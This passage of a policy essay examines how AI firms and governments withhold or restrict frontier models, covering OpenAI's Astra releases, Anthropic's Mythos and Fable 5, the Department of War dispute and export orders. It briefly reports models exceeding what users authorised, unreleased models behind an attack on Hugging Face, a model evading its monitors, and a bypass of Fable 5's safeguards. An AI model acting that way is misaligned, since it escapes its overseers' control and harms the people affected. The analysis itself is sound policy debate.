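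In September OpenAI refused deployment more narrowly, releasing a model but holding back one of its capabilities. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that OpenAI had named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to cross the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, while other customers would get a version that refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Holding back one capability is easier to justify than withholding the whole model, provided the restriction works, because customers who don't need that capability, such as a hospital that wants help with its records, lose nothing.

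Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

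The comparison helps explain why this refusal needs less justification than the Mythos one. A customer who can't buy a car with bad brakes hasn't lost much. Mythos, however, worked extremely well, and the people Anthropic excluded wanted it for the same reason Anthropic worried about it. But outsiders could hardly check OpenAI's reason. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what staying within scope meant. He argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

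### Did limited access protect anyone else?

Defenders of programmes like Glasswing usually argue that they protect everyone, including people who never use the model, because most of the world runs on software made by a few large firms. Mosk provides the best evidence so far on whether this is true.

He compares 13 firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026, using the public records of disclosed software flaws. If N is the number of flaws in firm i's products published in month t, he estimates

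log(1 + N) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × (firm i has access in month t) + error.

The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more flaws than a small router maker, and δₜ accounts for anything that affects every firm in a given month. β is then the effect of access, as long as the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk finds a β of 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. As a check, he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

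Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month at the average firm, which is the clearest sign that Mythos was responsible. But reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024, so something besides Mythos probably contributed to the increase.

A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gives a β of 0.339, or an increase of about 40%. That comparison stops in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers just two months of access. Some of the 26 firms might also have been among the unnamed organisations that got the model at launch, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. It seems safe to conclude that access increased disclosures substantially, but the claim that it more than doubled them is less certain.

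The evidence on attacks is weaker still. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited fell mainly because the total number of flaws rose so much. The number exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month across the participating firms. Mosk can rule out a doubling in that number but not a moderate change in either direction. So attackers don't seem to have used the additional flaws, but there is no sign yet that they carried out fewer attacks.

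Outsiders did benefit in some ways. Anyone who uses the participants' software can install the repairs. Linux distributors, whose security teams had no access to Mythos, passed the repairs on as quickly as before, typically within a day. The independent researchers who found fewer flaws in the participants' code found about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. These changes are small, however. Mosk estimates that researchers who had mostly worked on the participants' code found about one fewer flaw there every two years, and the same arithmetic implies about one more elsewhere every three years. Some of the decline may also have begun before the launch.

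The study can't show whether the excluded firms were safer overall, because it uses them as the comparison group. If Glasswing had made Chinese firms worse off, for example by sending attackers towards their products, the participants would have looked better by comparison. Mosk also doesn't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. He shows that defenders with the model found more flaws than defenders without it, which is also a reason to give it to more defenders. Whether limited access was better than general release depends on what attackers, who never had Mythos, would have done with it.

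There may also be a limit to how many more defenders the world can use at once. Anthropic said that its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them not yet disclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Vendors did not become noticeably slower at repairing the flaws he tracked, but he could track only those they eventually fixed and disclosed. If flaws are already being found faster than vendors can repair them, another thousand participants searching the same code would mostly add to the backlog. That is a good reason not to give every researcher access to search Microsoft's code, but a poor reason to deny access to a company that wants to search its own.

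### Commercial motives and favoured partners

Withholding or limiting a model can be good for business. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell gets a lot of publicity, and one that offers the model to a dozen of the world's largest companies, with free credits, may win customers it will keep for years. But Mosk's estimate becomes slightly larger when he leaves Anthropic out, so the company's own part in the programme doesn't explain his results.

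One test of a company's sincerity is how much it loses by refusing. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out further restraints on the company's models: it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by at least six weeks, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he also said that no incident had caused the training delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

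A new public company that gives up revenue in this way is probably not just posing. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that it is still racing to build superintelligence. Giving up revenue is also evidence only of sincerity. A company can sincerely give up a billion dollars to prevent a harm that was never likely, and this does not help the patients who go without its model.

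The advantage to large partners is a more serious problem, because it exists even if everyone acts in good faith. A flaw in a widely used operating system puts millions of people at risk, so it makes sense to start with the firms that can repair such software. This justifies choosing Microsoft over a small firm whose program has a hundred users, but not choosing a large bank over a smaller one because the large bank is an important customer. Outsiders can't tell which reason the developer acted on unless it publishes its criteria. Size is also a poor measure of importance, since a few volunteers may maintain free software that thousands of companies depend on.

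A developer could meet much of this objection by letting organisations apply, stating how many people rely on each applicant's software, and setting a date for the arrangement to end unless the developer renews it. None of these steps would require giving attackers the model. The end date is especially useful because the reason for favouring some defenders disappears once attackers have something comparable.

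### Models that only their makers use

A company that withholds a model from the public often keeps using it. According to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

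OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company was responsible for its own use of models as well as what it released, and that it might hold back even at a cost. The report relies on anonymous sources, who may be more worried than their colleagues, but neither company denied the problem, and Anthropic nearly conceded the employees' main point.

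Whether a company can consistently refuse to release a model and still use it internally depends on the risk it fears. If it fears that criminals would use the model to break into banks, as with Mythos, it can reasonably let its own engineers use the model under supervision. If it fears that the model will exceed its instructions, the danger remains even when only employees use it. Unreleased OpenAI models, for example, were responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

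A developer that withholds its best model but uses it internally to build the next one may also lengthen its lead over everyone it has excluded. Its refusal then works more like a rule that applies to everyone except the developer.

Anthropic has begun to limit its own use of its models. In November it said that it had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Two weeks is a short wait. Anthropic's policy also recommends that developers of models that can automate much of AI research restrict and monitor their own staff, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

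### Should employees have a veto?

If executives have a financial interest in releasing a model and the staff who tested it think it is unsafe, one solution is to let the staff stop the release. At present they mostly have channels for complaint, which don't give them that power. Anthropic expanded its own channels in early 2026, letting employees inquire informally about possible breaches of its safety policy and protecting those who report one from retaliation.

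The institutional veto in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* was meant to let researchers and affected communities block military uses of research, but a company could adapt its design. The veto would apply only when a predefined danger appeared, and a group would decide instead of an individual. The other side could appeal, and nobody could punish those who had objected. The paper's closest precedent is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve US research on human subjects before it begins, however promising the study. The United States introduced these boards after the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

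The paper also offers a small model of why a veto would help. If n people or bodies share responsibility for a decision, and each coordinates with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With six of them and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. A veto raises it to 100%, but only by assumption. The history of review boards is better evidence, and it is mixed. According to the paper, the boards have prevented serious abuses, but they consider only risks to the people in a study, vary in quality, and can be captured by institutions.

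The case for a staff veto is strongest where employees know something that the board doesn't. A tester who has watched a model evade its monitors can judge that danger better than a director who has read a summary. But it is odd to let employees decide for everyone. Nobody outside the company chose them, many of them own its shares, and they don't answer to the patients who would go without the model. A final veto would move the decision from a few executives to a somewhat larger group of engineers, who are also unaccountable.

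A power to delay would keep most of the benefit. For example, a company could let a third of its safety staff suspend a release for thirty days by stating in writing which threshold they believed the model had crossed. The board would have to answer them in writing before going ahead. Anthropic delayed training a model by six weeks when no incident forced it to, so thirty days should be manageable. The power would also have to cover internal deployment, or executives could avoid it by using the model only within the company.

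## Companies that refuse a government customer

Most customers who dislike a developer's terms can only complain or buy elsewhere. A government can also order the developer to supply the product, forbid other firms to use it, or declare the developer a danger to the country. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened Anthropic with the first of these measures and took the other two because the company would not permit two uses of its model Claude.

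### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model.

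That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Under such a clause the supplier can no longer rule out any lawful use, and in practice the department's lawyers are the first to interpret what the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include the clause.

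On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

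More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Anthropic received formal notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

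The notices relied on two different laws. Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court on 9 March. It won one case and lost the other.

### Section 3252 and the California judgment

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it because it feared suppliers could insert malicious code into military networks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on it or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered.

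On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She held that the law concerns covert attacks and that Anthropic had argued openly about the terms of a contract. The department's whole case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, that the model doesn't change by itself, and that the department tests each new version before using it.

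The government then stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might plant something in a future model, and that the department no longer trusted the company. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could tamper with their products, and that a supplier doesn't become an enemy of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms.

Anthropic also claimed that the government had punished it for its speech. To win, it had to show that the Constitution protected that speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Officials had left unusually direct evidence of their motives. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly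 hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in his announcement.

The government answered that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation. Judge Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in place for two years, the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing is less conclusive than she suggests, since the talks were failing around the time the press began covering them. The memo's wording is better evidence, because Michael gave Anthropic's publicity as a reason for distrusting the company.

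She found serious faults in the procedure too. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed any less intrusive measure. The Fifth Amendment also required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because the government had shown no urgent reason to skip these steps. A hearing would have let the company explain that it had no access to the models it had delivered.

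Lin set aside the designation and the ban on doing business with military contractors, which the government admitted no law had authorised. Her injunction also covers the steps other agencies took to carry out Trump's order. But her ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract, and the department remained free to choose a different AI supplier through lawful means, as MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported.

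### Section 4713 and the D.C. Circuit

The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this law's definition differs in covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product.

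In April a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the same panel upheld the exclusion two to one.

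Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the judges pointed to tasks Claude had already refused to do for government users, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

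The two courts disagree less about the technology than their results suggest. Judge Lin was mostly answering the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit was concerned with what the company had built into it before delivery. The majority also had a good point about motive, since if a missile defence system won't fire, its designers' good intentions don't protect the people under the missile.

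The evidence of past refusals is weaker. In California, the government pressed the example of the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin also recorded that, before the ban, Amodei told the department the company had no objection to what appears to have been the same overseas use.

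A larger problem with the majority's definition is that every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Mondaq (2026) concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can now all count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. A definition that covers nearly every developer does little to identify the dangerous ones. Identifying them then depends on the law's other requirements, such as showing that less intrusive measures aren't available, and the majority accepted the department's word on that requirement fairly readily.

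On retaliation, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its advocacy on AI policy. The California court may have ruled differently partly because it was judging different measures. Refusing a contract term easily explains why the department would keep Claude out of its own contracts. It is much weaker as an explanation for why the Treasury would give up Claude, or why a defence contractor should have to stop using it to answer customers' emails.

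Section 4713 normally requires officials to notify a company and let it respond before they exclude it. The majority accepted that the department had not done this but called the error harmless, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It also rejected the due process claim, saying the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them afterwards. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that the notice arrived on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March, ten days after the company had sued.

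Calling the error harmless makes some sense on the majority's view of the case, since Anthropic never denied that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. But as a general rule, this reasoning would excuse officials from listening to a company whenever they had already made up their minds.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not mean it for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's definition treats open and hidden restrictions alike, although an open one is less dangerous because the buyer can plan around it.

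The ruling leaves the exclusion in force. The department can forbid contractors to use Claude on its contracts, though Mondaq notes that they may generally still use it in unrelated work. Lin's injunction also stands, because it concerns the other law. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

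### Who should settle lawful military uses?

The government's central argument is that voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in a war, but they can't remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company can't reasonably become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

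The best evidence for this side is Michael's account of the negotiations. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A general facing an attack shouldn't have to wait for a software company's approval or guess how the company will interpret "mass surveillance" next year.

But the word "lawful" settles less than the government implies, because Congress has never really decided whether officials may use AI to combine the personal records that they can already buy. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the executive decide instead. Anthropic's limits would substitute the judgement of a private company, which has no more democratic authority, but Anthropic was deciding only what its own product would do. Congress could settle the question for everyone by passing a law, although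 a law permitting the surveillance still wouldn't oblige Anthropic to help with it.

The longer a customer needs to replace a product, the closer the supplier's refusal comes to a veto. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, and if so, Anthropic could block very little. But the department also gave itself six months to remove Claude, and a refusal during that time could have left a unit without a tool it relied on. The government's complaint is therefore much stronger against a supplier that objects during an operation than against one that states its limits before signing. Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A contract could address the remaining worry by listing prohibited uses in advance and barring the supplier from adding any during an operation.

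Anthropic bases its own case on its knowledge of the model and its responsibility for what it supplies. In his emails to Michael, Amodei said the limits came from how Claude behaved in training and testing, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. If a developer risks ruin by saying that its model isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, fewer developers will say so, and Congress will have to decide without hearing from the people who tested the model. In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage this kind of professional debate.

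Expertise is a stronger justification for refusing weapons work than for refusing surveillance work. Anthropic can test how often Claude misidentifies a target. But Anthropic's objection to surveillance was largely about what the law ought to say, and its engineers know no more about that than other citizens do. Still, people don't need expertise to decline to take part in something they think is wrong.

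### Declining a contract and being punished for it

Suppose a caterer turns down a contract to cook for an army base, and the army hires someone else. The caterer loses money, but he hasn't been punished. The army would be punishing him if it then told all its suppliers to stop eating at his restaurant. His right to decline means the army can't make him cook, but he needs a separate protection to stop it from using its other powers to punish him for declining.

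Using the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions would have overridden Anthropic's right to decline. The government only threatened to do this, and the threat was hard to reconcile with its designation of Anthropic as a danger to national security, because it implied that Claude was essential to that security. The government's actual actions mostly raise the question of penalties.

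Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A commentary in Lawfare likewise argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. This argument seems right about the department's direct purchases, but it doesn't cover everything the department might reasonably want.

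If a drone maker builds Claude into a drone and the department buys it, the department depends on Claude without having bought anything from Anthropic. The government told Judge Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers couldn't deal with such subcontractors. She answered that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred. Those rules help only once the government has started proceedings against the firm. It would be simpler to require in the contract that the drone not contain Claude. That would achieve much of what the D.C. Circuit allowed, without officially labelling Anthropic a security risk.

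The label alone does considerable damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company, and Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Both figures come from Anthropic, and its revenue grew after Lin first blocked the measures in March. But a company deciding whether to refuse a future government demand will consider what might have happened without the injunction.

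A government can also use its freedom not to buy to punish a company. Judge Lin observed that the department could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly denying contracts to firms that dealt with Anthropic. US law puts some limits on this. The Supreme Court has given independent contractors some of the protection that public employees have when they speak on matters of public concern, but courts weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

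The government doesn't have to keep buying Claude, but that doesn't settle whether everything it did to Anthropic was acceptable. It may reject a product because of what the product won't do, and require its contractors not to use it in their government work, but it may not use its purchasing power to silence a critic. An official who wants to drop a critic can easily disguise the decision as a legitimate one by citing the price, and few will post their reasons on social media as Hegseth and Trump did.

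### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2026

Google had refused the same customer eight years earlier with much less trouble. It was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

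The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google went on to win other defence work. The objection about a private veto hardly applies to Google, since it finished the contract and left. Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its limits, which requires more of the customer but also gives the supplier some influence over how the military uses AI. Google gave up that influence over Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, later supplied a Maven system that used Claude, until the Pentagon had Claude removed in 2026.

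Google's policy did not last either. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or such surveillance, and by the end of that year its Gemini model was available on GenAI.mil. A company is entitled to change its policy, but a government that depends on a supplier's restraint, or a public that trusts in it, should notice how easily Google changed its own.

Hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement that let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its own safety systems. The published wording tied these limits largely to existing law and department policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

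In an internal memo that the press obtained and Judge Lin describes, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". OpenAI is a rival that had just taken his customer, so his opinion should be discounted somewhat. But a limit tied to existing rules does give less protection than an independent one. The department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, including the review it requires before fielding them, and a promise to follow surveillance law doesn't address the complaint that the law is out of date.

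OpenAI's arrangement avoids a dispute over who makes the final decision, unless its safety systems block something the department considers lawful. In that case, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to apply to OpenAI too, because a company that sets its model to refuse a task is controlling how the model operates, whatever its contract says about lawful purposes.

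## Governments that stop others from deploying

When the Department of War gave up Claude, nearly everyone else could still use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went much further by forbidding Anthropic to let foreigners use two of its models without a licence. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use them. The European Union can also make a company recall a model, but its law sets out beforehand who may do this and how the company can respond.

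### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards that restricted certain cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to selected users, as Mythos Preview had been in April.

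On 12 June, shortly after the models' release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own engineers. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, the requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violating it.

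In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order was about foreigners' access, but the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off that evening for everyone, including any organization with an entirely American staff.

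The concern was that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of how serious this was and how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the model or take it down. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

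If Sacks is right, the letter was less of a surprise than its timing suggests. But Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence, and a company can't do much with a warning if it doesn't know exactly what it has to fix.

### Is using a model online an export?

The US Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter that requires a licence for specified exports from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one against all foreigners worldwide, which the article calls unprecedented.

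His order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California hands controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, US law treats this as sending the code to Brazil. The law applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and it's doubtful that answering someone's question online releases either.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main reasons for doubt. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department's own export bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law already covered such access.

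The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and export rules still don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

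A better argument for the government is that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify controlling those answers. But it would justify blocking every foreigner's access to the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

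The order's legal basis was strongest for employees who handle the weights, because they have access to the technology itself. But applying it to them may have undermined its purpose. Rozenshtein points out that it could keep foreign researchers away from a model whose safeguards the government wanted them to repair.

The provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered civilians in countries such as Denmark. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process attached to that second provision.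 They also asked what tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, gave some answers to a House committee in July. He said there had been no interagency review because "is informed" letters don't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department.

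Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority at least plausible, and stronger than its case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. That seems a fair assessment of the government's position. Congress had not written a law for this problem, so officials who believed the danger was real could rely only on one that fit it poorly.

### How the order ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech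 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Export control decisions are hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that a decision was unreasonable or poorly explained. Legion's argument about statutory powers was of a kind the court could consider, but the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court had nothing left to stop. US courts do sometimes decide a dispute that is already over, if it is likely to recur and would again end before they could rule.

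Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. DW describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

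Anthropic had also trained an improved safeguard, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* adds that, according to the company, government testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The improvement is the best evidence that the intervention achieved something. But if the testers also rated the old safeguards highly, it is harder to see why the government had to cut off every foreigner while Anthropic improved them.

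### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

While Anthropic was negotiating, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A post by the blogger Zvi, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes a report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. When OpenAI launched a limited preview on 26 June, it put this more mildly, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

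Lutnick had at least sent Anthropic a formal order. OpenAI received a request it was legally free to decline, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A software firm left out of the preview couldn't easily sue, because the government had not formally forbidden anything and OpenAI had no duty to serve the firm. The government may have had an equally good reason in both cases, but outsiders could not assess its choice of which customers got the preview.

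In the government's favour, GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so nobody lost a tool they depended on, and the delay was short. According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios, officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The delay to OpenAI's model is also some evidence that the June order was not simply an attack on Anthropic, a suspicion that the earlier dispute with the Department of War had encouraged.

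OpenAI went along with the process but, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), said such government access should not become the long-term default. Zvi criticized the lack of rules much more harshly, and also observed that a staggered release slows deployment but not development, so the approvals did nothing about the risks of internal use.

### What has replaced these decisions

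The US already had a formal policy when Lutnick sent his letter. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that agencies would set the threshold for a covered model through a classified test, and that the order gave no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

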